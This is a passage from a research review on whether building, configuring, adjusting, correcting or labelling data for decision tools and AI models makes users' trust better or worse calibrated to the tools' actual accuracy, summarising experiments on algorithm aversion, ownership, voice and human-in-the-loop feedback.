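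Building therefore made people like the portfolio more but did not change how they used or judged it. Even this increase may be partly an artefact, since participants had no money at stake when they reported their attachment and may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

Several features of the experiment may explain why the IKEA effect did not appear. Participants set their price while looking at a chart of the portfolio's possible payoffs, which limited wishful thinking. Few clinic staff have such clear information to consult. The experiment took 46 minutes on average, whereas a design project can take months. The portfolio was also a digital product that participants could not customise. In Pelled's analysis, the average effect for such products was 0.29 standard deviations and not reliably different from zero. For digital products that people could customise, it was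 0.63, although the difference between the two kinds of product narrowly missed statistical significance. Users who choose a tool's goals or inputs are customising it, so the portfolio result may not apply to them.

Other research on investors also suggests that choosing matters more than assembling. Brunner and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Merkle and Ungeheuer, which found that investors who pick their own securities are more likely to underestimate how closely their portfolio follows the stock market. This is a calibration error about risk, though these investors may also differ from others in other ways.

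Ownership can also affect what people do. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) compared goals that people wrote themselves with goals that a language model wrote for them. The more a person felt that a goal was their own at the start, the more likely they were to have acted on it two weeks later. Ownership accounted for 32% of the effect of authorship on action. Similarly, a user might keep relying on a decision tool because she feels it is hers. This would help or do harm depending on how good the tool is, and she could do it without overestimating the tool's accuracy.

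### Whether people regard a configured model as theirs

Few people build an AI model from scratch, but many configure one by giving it instructions, examples and rules, and some come to regard it as their own. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in August 2026 about one task they had done with AI that felt like their own work and one that did not. Several respondents felt they had adapted a model to themselves so thoroughly that it was now their AI. One had given it samples of past work, directions about tone, and a list of things not to say.

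Approving the AI's output was not enough to make people feel that the work was theirs. "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one respondent wrote. People kept a sense of ownership when they led the work, went through several versions or rewrote the result, but lost it when they could not understand what the AI had produced. One respondent who did not understand much of an AI-written codebase would not call it their own work, which fits the idea that ownership comes from knowing something intimately.

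The survey shows that this attachment exists but not how common it is. Only 52 people completed it, most of them heavy AI users. The researchers recruited them through their own networks, social media and university mailing lists. The questions were mainly about ownership of the work, and respondents themselves brought up ownership of the model. The researchers did not ask them how accurate they thought their model was.

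Experiments on writing have similar results. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), AI assistance lowered writers' sense of owning their text by 0.85 or 1.03 points, depending on the kind of assistance, and personalisation raised it by 0.43 points. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes earlier work in which people felt more ownership when they inserted the AI's suggestions by hand than when the software inserted them. So configuring a model may make people feel that its output is theirs, though perhaps less than if they had done the work alone.

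### Feeling more in control than one is

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer used the term "illusion of control" for people's tendency to feel they have more influence over an outcome than they do. A user who adjusts a tool and sees its output change may conclude that she has made it more accurate, and so expect better results. The best direct evidence is the experiment by Kahai and colleagues, in which building a model raised people's expectations but did not improve their decisions.

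Even real control over a tool can mislead users about its accuracy. Suppose the clinic's tool is used on 100 patients, 20 of whom will miss their appointments. It flags 20 patients, 10 of them correctly, so it makes 10 false alarms and overlooks 10 patients who will not come. A receptionist then lowers the threshold for a flag. The tool now flags 30 patients, 15 of them correctly, and she is pleased that it catches five more missed appointments. But it also makes five more false alarms, so it is still right for 80 of the 100 patients. Changing the balance between the two kinds of error may be well worth doing, but it has not made the tool more accurate overall.

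*Vibe Interventions* notes that people's sense of agency with generative AI may depend on whether they can see that their input meaningfully changes the result. Designers could therefore strengthen the feeling of control by making the effect of each adjustment visible, without making the adjustments more useful. Wei and colleagues leave open whether their respondents' ways of personalising a model are effective, or even unique to them. Where these methods are ineffective, the feeling of control should raise the calibration gap regardless of the tool's quality.

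### Having a say

Involvement can raise trust even if people don't build or adjust anything. When someone in charge asks for people's views and takes those views seriously, they tend to see the procedure as fair, which makes them more willing to accept the decision and trust the person who made it. Researchers call the opportunity to express a view "voice".

Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza (1995), in *Building Commitment, Attachment, and Trust in Strategic Decision-Making Teams*, tested how existing management teams responded to whether the leader considered members' input and how much that input influenced the decision. Both affected members' commitment to the decision, attachment to the group and trust in the leader, partly by changing how fair members thought the procedure was.

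The same result implies that an invitation to take part can backfire. Suppose two receptionists each ask the designers to give the tool information about bus routes. The designers discuss it with one and explain why the data would not help, but never reply to the other. Both will use the same tool, yet the first is likely to trust its makers more than the second does. If that trust carries over to the tool, she will also rate it as more accurate.

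Korsgaard and colleagues measured trust in a leader, not in a tool, so the last step is an assumption. A user could reasonably take that step, since a team that listens to its users may well build a better tool. But attentive designers can also build a bad tool, and the receptionist who got an explanation knows no more about its error rate than the one who was ignored.

*Procedural justice in authority relations* (Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke, 2007) reports two experiments in which having a voice had less influence on people's judgements of a procedure when their outcomes depended strongly on an authority's decisions. The researchers' explanation is that such people assume the authority may not consider their views. A consultant who can leave a project might therefore be more impressed by a consultation meeting than an employee whose job depends on the tool.

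### Watching the tool fail

People involved in developing a tool usually see more of its failures than other users do, because designers need to find failures to fix them. This could lower trust too far. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and its designers show staff 50 cases, 25 that it got right and 25 chosen because it got them wrong. A nurse who thinks these cases are typical will estimate the tool's accuracy at 50%, a calibration gap of −30 points. If she knows how the designers chose the cases, she can learn from the errors without making this mistake. Seeing more failures might also explain some of the doubt among builders in MacKenzie's certainty trough.

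*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) describes experiments in which people bet on an AI's predictions. At one point, the researchers had the AI give a series of one to nine wrong answers with high confidence. More errors led to smaller bets, until the effect levelled off. Participants also became worse at judging whether the AI was right. This ability began to recover by the 40th prediction, 25 predictions after the errors, but people continued to bet less and so earned less than they could have.

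Later work gives reason to think builders might react differently. According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, people reject algorithms after seeing errors because they cannot relate the errors to how the algorithm works. A builder who knows that a wrong prediction came from a mislabelled record has less reason to doubt the tool's other predictions. Builders may see more errors than other people but lose less trust over each one, and it is not clear which effect is stronger.

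Some of Wei and colleagues' respondents felt more ownership of their own work after the AI failed, because rejecting a bad output helped them work out what they wanted. This does not mean that they trusted the AI more.

### What each mechanism predicts

Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same person and cancel out. If ownership raises a nurse's estimate by 10 points and the errors she saw lower it by 10, she will seem unaffected by months of involvement. To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers need to vary the quality of the tool.

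An experiment that uses only a good tool cannot easily show whether involved users learned how accurate it is or simply became attached to it. If newcomers expect a tool to be right 75% of the time and it is actually right 90% of the time, learning should raise involved users' estimates, but so should ownership, a feeling of control, and the experience of being heard. An estimate above 90% would point to one of the last three, but estimates have little room to rise above that. If the tool is right only 60% of the time, learning should lower the estimate, while the other three should still raise it.

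Testing only a bad tool is not enough either, because learning and excessive attention to errors would both lower trust in it, and the two can be told apart only with a good tool. An experiment therefore needs both a good tool and a bad one, and users who do not know which they have.

| Mechanism | Good tool (right 90% of the time) | Bad tool (right 60% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Estimate rises towards 90% | Estimate falls towards 60% |
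| Ownership | Estimate rises and may pass 90% | Estimate rises, so overtrust grows |
| Feeling of control | Estimate rises and may pass 90% | Estimate rises, so overtrust grows |
| Voice, when designers consider the input | Estimate rises and may pass 90% | Estimate rises, so overtrust grows |
| Voice, when designers ignore the input | Estimate falls further below 90% | Estimate falls and may drop below 60% |
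| Attention to errors | Estimate falls further below 90% | Estimate falls and may drop below 60% |

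## Experiments in which users choose or adjust the model

In Kasper's 1985 business game, people who built their own decision models forecast their firm's results better than those who did not. But they were predicting the firm's performance, not the model's, so the result provides little evidence about calibration. Because the comparison group built no models, the benefit may also have come from having a model rather than from building it.

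### Choosing a forecasting model

Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes (2002), in *Influence of user participation on DSS use and decision accuracy*, tested two versions of a forecasting program in a laboratory. In the first version, users could change the look of the screen and choose the forecasting model from several alternatives, which they could test beforehand. In the second, users could do neither. The program picked the best model for them, and the researchers told them why that was an advantage. Both versions then showed the forecast as a point on a graph, which users could accept or move with the mouse.

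Users who chose the model were much more satisfied with the forecasts than users who had no choice, but their final forecasts were slightly less accurate overall. In about half the cases, they chose a model with a high forecast error. When they chose a model close to the best one, their final forecasts were much more accurate than the other group's, but the poor choices outweighed this advantage.

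The group that liked its forecasts much more had slightly less accurate ones, so a manager who chose between the two versions by user satisfaction would have bought the less accurate one. Both groups gave similar ratings for ease of use and usefulness, which suggests that the preference was specific to the forecasts. This fits the idea that people value what they helped to make. However, the first version gave users control over the screen as well as the model, and either could have raised satisfaction. Users can also enjoy choosing a model and still know that it is mediocre.

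People who chose a nearly optimal model did much better than people who received the optimal one, probably because they adjusted its forecasts less. Fildes, Goodwin and Lawrence (2003), in *The Design Features of Forecasting Support Systems and their Effectiveness*, describe a study, apparently an earlier report of the same experiment, in which users were less inclined to adjust forecasts they had helped to derive. Leaving a good model's forecasts alone kept them accurate, while the other group probably made good forecasts worse by adjusting them. People who found a good model may also have been better forecasters to begin with.

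The same reluctance to interfere did harm when the model was poor. Fildes and colleagues report that users accepted poor advice they had helped to derive more readily than better advice they had no part in. Users relied too much on their own model and too little on the program's, so involvement increased reliance without making it more appropriate.

Lawrence and colleagues' experiment also complicates an older argument for involving users. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1992 review by Alavi and Joachimsthaler, which pooled studies of decision support systems and found that user involvement was the most influential factor in the systems' success. But those studies measured success in various ways, and the result can depend on the measure. In Lawrence and colleagues' experiment, letting users choose the model was a clear success in terms of satisfaction but a slight failure in terms of accuracy.

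Users often got poor forecasts because they left the model's settings at unsuitable default values. More practice at choosing might not have solved this problem. In *The process of using a forecasting support system*, Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2007) traced how individual users worked with an experimental system. People who reported similar familiarity with statistics chose and adjusted models in very different ways, but each person's approach was very consistent. Someone who starts with a bad approach may therefore keep using it. However, Fildes and colleagues mention an earlier study in which users who spent a larger share of their time practising tended to forecast more accurately, although more capable users may also be more willing to practise.

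Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, tested three designs of forecasting software with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The workers adjusted sales forecasts based on real data from the retailer Walmart. Two of the designs broke each forecast down into a trend, a weekly cycle, a yearly cycle and the effect of special events, and one of these let users adjust the components separately. Seeing the components reduced harmful adjustments, but letting users change them led to the most harmful adjustments overall, and the results varied widely. Users were most satisfied with the design that showed no components, and their comments suggested that the detail could overwhelm people without training.

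Making forecasts slightly harder to adjust may improve accuracy more than giving users extra freedom to adjust them. In an experiment that Fildes and colleagues cite, Goodwin found that users made significantly fewer damaging adjustments if they first had to ask the program for permission. Having to pick a reason from a list reduced the damage further. Users still adjusted forecasts that clearly needed it, so their reliance better matched the quality of each forecast.

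### Algorithm aversion and permission to adjust

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) summarise the experiments in which they named algorithm aversion a year earlier. Most participants were willing to rely on an algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance. Once they had seen it make mistakes, they were much more likely to choose a human's forecasts instead. Many did so even after watching the algorithm outperform the human and recognising that it was more accurate on average. Algorithm aversion therefore does not always come from misjudging accuracy, and a person with a calibration gap of zero could still refuse to use the tool.

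In three studies, Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, a form of outcome control. Participants estimated real high school students' percentile ranks on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could use a statistical model based on thousands of students. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid them more for accurate forecasts.

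In the first study, 288 participants in a university laboratory each made 20 forecasts. Of those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. The figure was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Instead of choosing, a fourth group saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

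All three groups with some control made significantly smaller errors than the group without any. They used the model more but were no better at forecasting themselves. The fourth group, which had full freedom, changed the model's forecasts by an average of 8.2 percentiles, compared with 4.7 for people who chose the model under the 10-percentile limit. Even so, seeing every forecast protected the fourth group from very large mistakes, and no member's average error exceeded 28 percentiles.

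The second study, with 816 participants on MTurk, tested how much control people need by varying how far they could adjust the model's forecasts. Of those who could not adjust the forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could adjust them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. Reducing the limit from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference. Participants who chose the model with a limit of 2 percentiles moved its forecasts by an average of 1.3, less than they were allowed.

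In the first two studies, participants decided whether to use the model before they had seen any results. The third study, with 818 people on MTurk, tested whether people would keep using the model after learning how large the errors were. In the first round of 10 forecasts, half the participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, but not significantly more confident that it had performed well. Those who could adjust the forecasts freely made significantly larger errors than those who had to use them unchanged.

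Participants then learned their average error and chose a method for 10 more forecasts. More than 80% of each group chose to use the model in some way. Of those who could adjust its forecasts in the first round, 30% now chose to use the model unadjusted, compared with 12% of those who could not. The people who could adjust also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves, and estimated its error as smaller relative to their own. This is the best evidence in the three studies that being able to adjust a model's outputs changes what people believe about the model.

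In the second round, people who used only their own judgement were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted the model freely, 18.2 for those who used it unchanged and 17.9 for those who adjusted it within the limit. The last two figures did not differ significantly. People chose their own method, so the differences partly reflect which people chose each one. But the researchers had randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that participants often made the model's forecasts worse. They argue that organisations may have to accept this loss of accuracy because people who refuse the model altogether make even larger errors.

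### Later tests with other models and other kinds of control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), a conceptual replication, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues asked people to predict how many bicycles customers would hire in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. Participants knew that the machine-learning model was off by about 80 bicycles on average. Of the 180 people who had to choose whether to use it, 73.9% used it if they could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bicycles, compared with 51.1% if they could not. Another 100 people could use the predictions freely.

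Bohlen and colleagues also showed about half the participants graphs of how each factor affected the model's predictions. This transparency alone had no significant effect on whether people chose the model, which 63.9% did with the graphs and 60.2% did without them. People who saw the graphs made slightly smaller errors, but not significantly so. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would have required 1,289 participants by the researchers' calculation, so a small benefit is still possible. The researchers showed the graphs only once, before people knew they would have to choose, and did not measure whether anyone studied them.

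Letting people adjust forecasts seems to have quite a stable effect across these experiments. A further study by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people could adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles, provides a fourth comparison.

| Experiment | Chose the model when they could not adjust it | Chose the model when they could adjust it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory (limit of 10 percentiles) | 32% | 76% | 44 points |
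| Test scores, MTurk (limits of 2, 5 and 10 percentiles combined) | 47% | 70% | 23 points |
| Test scores, further study (limit of 5 percentiles) | 46% | 69% | 23 points |
| Bicycle hire (limit of 50 bicycles) | 51% | 74% | 23 points |

In three of the four comparisons, the increase was about 23 points. In the laboratory study it was nearly twice that, mainly because so few participants accepted a model they could not change. Anyone who planned a replication from the laboratory result alone would have expected too large an effect and might have recruited too few people to detect a smaller one.

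In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) repeated an earlier experiment on outcome control with participants from the online recruitment sites MTurk and Prolific. Their results only partly confirmed that outcome control reduces algorithm aversion, and they warned that such findings are hard to reproduce. A shorter account of the work, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, discusses the difficulty of replicating experiments that rely on crowd workers.

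One reason online samples can differ is that researchers recruit from different websites and use stricter or looser checks to screen participants. In the third of the original studies, Dietvorst and colleagues turned away 206 people who failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions. Another 154 left before being assigned to a group, and 54 more left before they had finished forecasting. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups, so it should not have biased the comparison.

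Cheng and Chouldechova also tested process control. Letting participants choose the training algorithm, the procedure by which a model learns from data, made them less averse to using the model, but letting them change the inputs, the facts the model uses, did not. Participants with both process and outcome control were no more willing to use the model than those with only one.

These results are hard to explain by learning. Most crowd workers probably know more about which facts might predict an outcome than about which training algorithm would work best, yet only the choice of algorithm made them more willing to use the model. Perhaps choosing an algorithm felt like a bigger decision, or choosing inputs drew attention to what the model leaves out. A second kind of control added nothing, much as Dietvorst and colleagues found that letting users adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles worked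 no better than letting them adjust by up to 2. In both cases, a little control seems to have had most of the effect that more control would have had.

Giving users control does not increase use in every setting. Unfried (2025), in *Overcoming Aversion to AI-Based Recommendation Systems in Innovation*, found that partial control over an AI's recommendations did not make people more likely to adopt the AI when voting on innovations. Adoption rose as voters gained experience with the system, and peer influence was the most effective driver in the long run. Algorithm aversion may also be less general than the term suggests. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, describe the evidence on it in managers' forecasting as mixed. If people are already willing to use an algorithm, there is less aversion to overcome by letting them adjust it.

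Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026) came close to testing a placebo in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*. They asked 181 people to rate how well three fictional job applicants fitted a vacancy, first alone and then after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. One group could set the AI's priorities, such as how much weight to give work experience or communication skills, and could decide whether it should consider the applicants' photos. The settings had no effect because the researchers had written all the recommendations in advance, which they told participants only at the end.

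Zysk and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the advice, divided by the distance between the two. Someone who first rates an applicant at 60, sees an AI rating of 80 and settles on 66 has moved 6 points out of 20, a weight of 0.3. The average was 0.30 in the group that set priorities and 0.06 in the group with no such control. The difference was large but not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. If it is real, a feeling of control increased reliance even though the tool had not improved.

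Being told that an experienced colleague had checked the AI's recommendations did lead people to give them significantly more weight, 0.33 on average. No colleague had checked them, but relying on the AI more was sensible because such a check would have been good evidence. People who set the priorities had learned what the AI was supposed to look for, but not how well it did so.

Hinrichs, Bui and Schneegass (2024), in *Exploring the Effects of User Input and Decision Criteria Control on Trust*, studied control in a workplace task, managing spare-parts stocks. Everyone can agree on what counts as an error in a forecast, but the right number of spare parts to order depends on how a business weighs the risk of running out against the cost of storage. A planner who tells a tool that running out would be very costly may trust its recommendations more because they now serve her purpose better.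 This added trust would be justified even if the tool predicted demand no more accurately. To know whether her trust is calibrated, researchers therefore have to measure both how well the tool serves the criteria she set and how accurately it predicts demand.

### Whether greater use means better calibration

In the experiments on test scores and bicycle hire, people who rejected the model usually did worse as a result. Letting participants adjust it therefore corrected under-reliance and helped many of them make better forecasts. In the laboratory, use of the model more than doubled, but participants' beliefs about its accuracy did not change comparably. In their first two studies, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to estimate the average error of the model and of their own forecasts, and found no interesting differences between the groups. One reason may be that participants already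 knew the model's average error and could repeat it.

People may have had a good reason to prefer a model they could adjust, even if they trusted it no more than before. Someone who expects to spot some of the model's mistakes should expect better results with her corrections than without them. But this cannot easily explain why a limit of 2 percentiles worked so well. Moving each forecast by at most 2 percentiles can reduce the average error by at most 2. A participant who expects to be off by 14 percentiles on average on her own, and knows that the model is off by 17.5, could at best bring the model's error down to 15.5, which is still worse than she expects to do alone.

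If people chose only on accuracy, the small adjustment should have persuaded only those who thought they could beat the model by less than 2 percentiles, but the share who chose the model rose by 21 points. About a fifth of the participants may have held that belief, but it seems more likely that many of them wanted some control for its own sake, which is also how Dietvorst and colleagues interpret the result. Their further study supports this interpretation. When the forecasts came from another person with the same average error as the algorithm, permission to adjust them raised the share who chose them from 21% to 41%. This increase was similar to the one for the algorithm, so the appeal of adjusting forecasts was not specific to algorithms.

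Beliefs did change in the third study, where people who had adjusted the model later rated it more highly relative to themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that satisfaction with the process may have carried over to the model. They also note another explanation. Participants who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they received no feedback about their own performance. Those who had adjusted the model did receive such feedback, and may have learned that the task was harder than it looked. Satisfaction with the process would raise people's opinion of a bad model as much as a good one, while learning how hard the task was would make their opinion more accurate. The researchers compared the groups' estimates with each other and not with the measured errors, so the result does not show which group was better calibrated.

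These experiments may also underestimate how well people can judge when to depart from a model. The models for test scores and bicycle hire used the same facts that participants saw, so participants had little to add. At work, a manager may know about a planned sales promotion that the model has no data on. Feddersen's review of field research describes managers at a British healthcare company who were good at choosing inaccurate statistical forecasts to revise, and whose large adjustments helped more often than their small ones. Even in the bicycle experiment, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions. Evidently, some people could start from the model's predictions and correct them where they were weak.

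It is hard to draw conclusions about calibration from these experiments, mainly because the models were generally more accurate than the people using them. Suppose people's own estimates are off by an average of 24 percentiles, and letting them adjust a model raises the share who use it from 47% to 70%, whatever its accuracy. Ignoring the effect of the adjustments themselves, the average error would fall from 21.2 to 19.8 percentiles if the model were off by 18, but rise from 26.8 to 28.2 if it were off by 30. The increase in use would correct undertrust in the more accurate model but produce overtrust in the less accurate one.

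People might reject a model if they knew it was off by 30 percentiles, and Dietvorst and colleagues say the effect they found could shrink or disappear with a much worse algorithm. They did not test this, since all three of their studies used the same model. Bohlen and colleagues also used a single model, and Zysk and colleagues did not vary the quality of their scripted recommendations.

Model quality varied in Lawrence and colleagues' experiment because users chose good models in some cases and poor ones in others. The variation was not random, so the people or cases with poor models may have differed in other ways. Still, users readily accepted poor forecasts they had helped to derive, which suggests that involvement can increase reliance on a bad model too.

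A direct test would randomly assign people a model that either does or does not outperform them, show them its past results, and let half of each group adjust it. Suppose that without adjustment, 47% use the good model and 20% use the bad one. If letting people adjust the model raises these figures to 70% and 43%, the gap stays at 27 points, and people have become more willing to use either model without getting better at telling which is good. If only use of the good model rises, to 70%, the gap grows to 50 points, and people's reliance matches the models' performance more closely.

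## Experiments in which users label data or correct errors

People who correct a tool's errors have to examine its mistakes one at a time, which people who choose a forecasting model or adjust its output may never do. People who label data for a tool that has not been built yet see none of its mistakes. If involvement calibrates trust by teaching people where a tool fails, correcting errors should improve calibration more than labelling data does. In the experiments so far, correcting errors has lowered trust or left it about the same, and labelling data has sometimes raised expectations, but neither has clearly made people judge a tool more accurately.

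### Correcting a face detector

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked 153 people to review a system that supposedly found human faces in photographs and drew a box around each one. The researchers had prepared all the boxes by hand. Participants' corrections therefore could not improve the system, so any difference in trust had to come from the participants themselves.

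Participants reviewed 90 images in three rounds of 30. One group only said whether the system had got each image right. The feedback group also corrected its mistakes by deleting boxes around things that were not faces and drawing boxes around faces the system had missed. The researchers told this group that the system was learning from their corrections.

The system's accuracy also followed one of three patterns. It rose from 70% in the first round to 80% and then 90%, stayed at 80% throughout, or fell from 90% to 80% and then 70%. Under all three patterns, the system was wrong on 18 of the 90 images, so its overall accuracy was 80%.

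People who gave feedback trusted the system significantly less than those who did not (F(1,147) = 7.61, p < 0.01), whether or not the system improved. If the two groups were about the same size, the difference was roughly 0.45 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the people who gave no feedback would then have trusted the system more than the average person who gave feedback.

Lower trust would have been an improvement if people had trusted the system too much to begin with. To check this, the researchers compared participants' estimates of the system's accuracy with its true accuracy. The two groups' errors differed significantly (F(1,147) = 6.99), and the people who gave feedback underestimated its accuracy. The paper shows the average estimates only in a graph and does not state the size of the underestimate. Feedback could have brought people closer to the truth only if the other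 group had overestimated the accuracy by a larger margin. The researchers do not describe the result that way, so the lower trust looks like undertrust.

Trust was also poorly calibrated to changes in accuracy. By the last round, the improving system was right 90% of the time and the deteriorating one 70%, but whether the system improved or deteriorated had no significant effect on what participants thought of it, even when they believed they were teaching it.

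Both groups had to decide whether the system was right or wrong about each image, so the feedback group did not just learn more about its faults. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that repairing a mistake makes it more memorable. Suppose it takes 5 seconds to approve a correct image and 20 seconds to repair a wrong one. In a round with 24 correct images and 6 wrong ones, a participant would spend two minutes on each kind. Half her time would go to errors, although only a fifth of the images were wrong. If she judged the system's accuracy by how the work felt, her estimate would be far too low.

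### Separating the work of correcting from the belief that it helps

The feedback group differed from the other group in two ways. Its members drew boxes, and they believed that the system was learning. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these two factors in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. They used the same face detector, now with a constant accuracy of 80%, and analysed responses from 107 people in four groups. Participants either repaired mistakes or only marked them. The researchers told them either that the system would update between rounds or that their answers would go to researchers for quality control. To make the updates believable, they had the software pause for 45 seconds between rounds.

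People's beliefs about the updates had no significant effect on their trust or their estimates. This is surprising because, in research on voice, people responded badly when someone ignored their input. However, the people who expected no updates had no reason to feel ignored, since the researchers had told them their answers would serve another purpose.

Repairing mistakes had a weaker effect than in 2020. Honeycutt and colleagues write in the abstract that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but their tests do not support this. Trust did not differ significantly between people who repaired mistakes and people who only marked them, and the difference in estimated accuracy was just short of significance (F(1,103) = 3.71). People who repaired mistakes gave more negative answers to a question about how the system had changed. This was the only significant effect, and it barely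 passed the threshold (F(1,103) = 3.95).

The follow-up does not refute the original finding, because an experiment with 107 people would have had only about a 64% chance of detecting the difference in trust found in 2020, even if correcting mistakes had caused all of it. It does not independently confirm the finding either, because the data for two of the four groups came from the 2020 experiment. Together, the two experiments suggest that correcting obvious mistakes can lower people's opinion of a tool somewhat, but the effect on trust is less certain than the 2020 result implied.

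All four groups thought the system was less accurate in the last round than in the first, although its accuracy never changed. Even people who only clicked "right" or "wrong" lowered their estimates. Some of the doubt users develop while working on a tool may therefore come from inspecting it for a long time, whether or not they can change anything.

### Correcting a text classifier

The same researchers got a different result with text. They used a program that decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and listed the five words that had most influenced its decision. To give it faults worth correcting, they made it treat three words, including "hardware", as signs of a history book. Participants reviewed 45 passages in three rounds, and the program classified 80% of the passages correctly in each round.

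One group reviewed the passages for quality control, with no suggestion that the program would change. A second group corrected the program's decisions and rated how relevant its five words were. A third did the same and also made its own list of the most relevant words. As with the faces, the researchers told both feedback groups that the program was learning from them, although it was not.

Giving feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy among 144 online workers or, in a second version of the experiment, among 94 computer science students. But in both versions, estimates of the program's accuracy rose from the first round to the last in every group. The researchers varied the order of the passages in the second version, which rules out the explanation that the easiest ones came last. Estimates also rose among people who had no reason to think the program was learning,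 so the belief that they had taught it cannot be the whole explanation.

When a user's estimate of a program's accuracy rises, it may be getting closer to the truth. If the program is right 80% of the time throughout, someone whose estimate rises from 65% after one round to 78% after three has moved closer to the true figure, while someone whose estimate rises from 80% to 93% has moved away from it. Both wrongly think the program improved, but only the second person ends up overtrusting it.

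Honeycutt and colleagues propose that the results differ because one kind of feedback is objective and the other is partly a matter of opinion. A photograph either has a face in a given place or it doesn't, so a participant who moves a box is correcting a machine's error. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best show that a passage is about history, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the program one's own judgment. The researchers cite work by Parra and Brusilovsky on a recommender of academic papers, in which people who could adjust it to their preferences rated the same recommendations as more relevant.

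The proposal is plausible but untested. The researchers did not vary subjectivity within an experiment, and the two tasks differ in other ways. Unlike the face detector, the text program gave reasons for its decisions. Reading a passage also takes longer than looking at a photograph, so correcting a mistake may have added proportionally less work to the text task. The text program's main task was also not subjective, although the choice of words was, since every passage came from one of two textbooks and a fifth of the answers were plainly wrong.

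### Debugging as training

These experiments presented correcting errors as a way to help the system, whereas He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, used it to train users. They expected that people who had debugged an AI would estimate its accuracy better and know when to follow it.

The 234 participants had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. The AI was based on BERT, a language model from 2018, and highlighted the ten words that had counted most in its decision. Each participant judged ten reviews, first alone and then with the AI's advice, which was right in eight cases out of ten. Next, 177 of them debugged eight more reviews by adjusting the highlights and saying whether the advice was correct. They then learned the right answer and which highlights they had missed. The other 57 made ordinary decisions about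 the same eight reviews and did not learn the answers. Finally, everyone judged ten more reviews with the AI's advice.

Debugging did not improve people's estimates of the AI's accuracy. The AI was right in 8 cases out of 10 both before and after the exercise, but people's average estimate was 6.0 before and 5.9 after.

Participants made both kinds of reliance error slightly more often after debugging. When they started with the wrong answer and the AI had the right one, they failed to switch 62% of the time before debugging and 70% after (under-reliance). When they started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they gave up their own answer 36% of the time before and 39% after (over-reliance). The share of correct final decisions fell from 67% to 63%. Only this fall in accuracy was clearly significant, and the people who debugged did not differ significantly from those who did not,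 so the experiment shows no benefit from debugging but does not prove that it did harm. Tiredness may have been partly to blame for the decline, since the sessions lasted 51 minutes on average.

He and colleagues suspect that people got a bad first impression of the AI. It was wrong in four of the eight debugging cases, because the researchers wanted to show its strengths and weaknesses equally. People who saw the worst cases first switched to correct advice 43% of the time before the exercise and 29% after it. But the order of the cases made no significant difference overall, and the average estimate of the AI's accuracy hardly changed. If the exercise put people off the AI, it affected their behavior more than their estimates of its accuracy.

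Participants judged their own results much more accurately than the AI's. Across both sets of reviews, they made about 6.4 correct final decisions in ten, and on average they guessed 6.6 for the first set and 6.4 for the second. By Kasper's definition, which concerns the decision that person and tool reach together, the group was well calibrated on average, though individuals were often off by one or two decisions. But participants underestimated how many cases the AI got right by about two in ten, so they did not see how much better they could have done by following it more often.

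Other attempts to improve reliance have also had mixed results. In 2026, Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted seven positive effects of such interventions on appropriate reliance, five negative effects and six cases with no explicit effect.

### Labelling images for agents that never ran

Labelling produced more favourable opinions in an experiment reported in *How Mock Model Training Enhances User Perceptions of AI Systems* (Mahmood, Ajaykumar and Huang, 2021). The 35 participants labelled images for four imaginary AI agents that would help self-driving cars recognise objects on the road. For two of the agents, they picked out examples of six given categories, such as stop signs and cyclists. For the other two, they chose which objects mattered and named them. For one agent in each pair, they also had to draw a box around every object.

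Participants also saw the training images for a fifth agent they had not helped train. When asked which of the five they would trust most in a self-driving car, 51% chose the agent for which they had picked the objects and drawn the boxes, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

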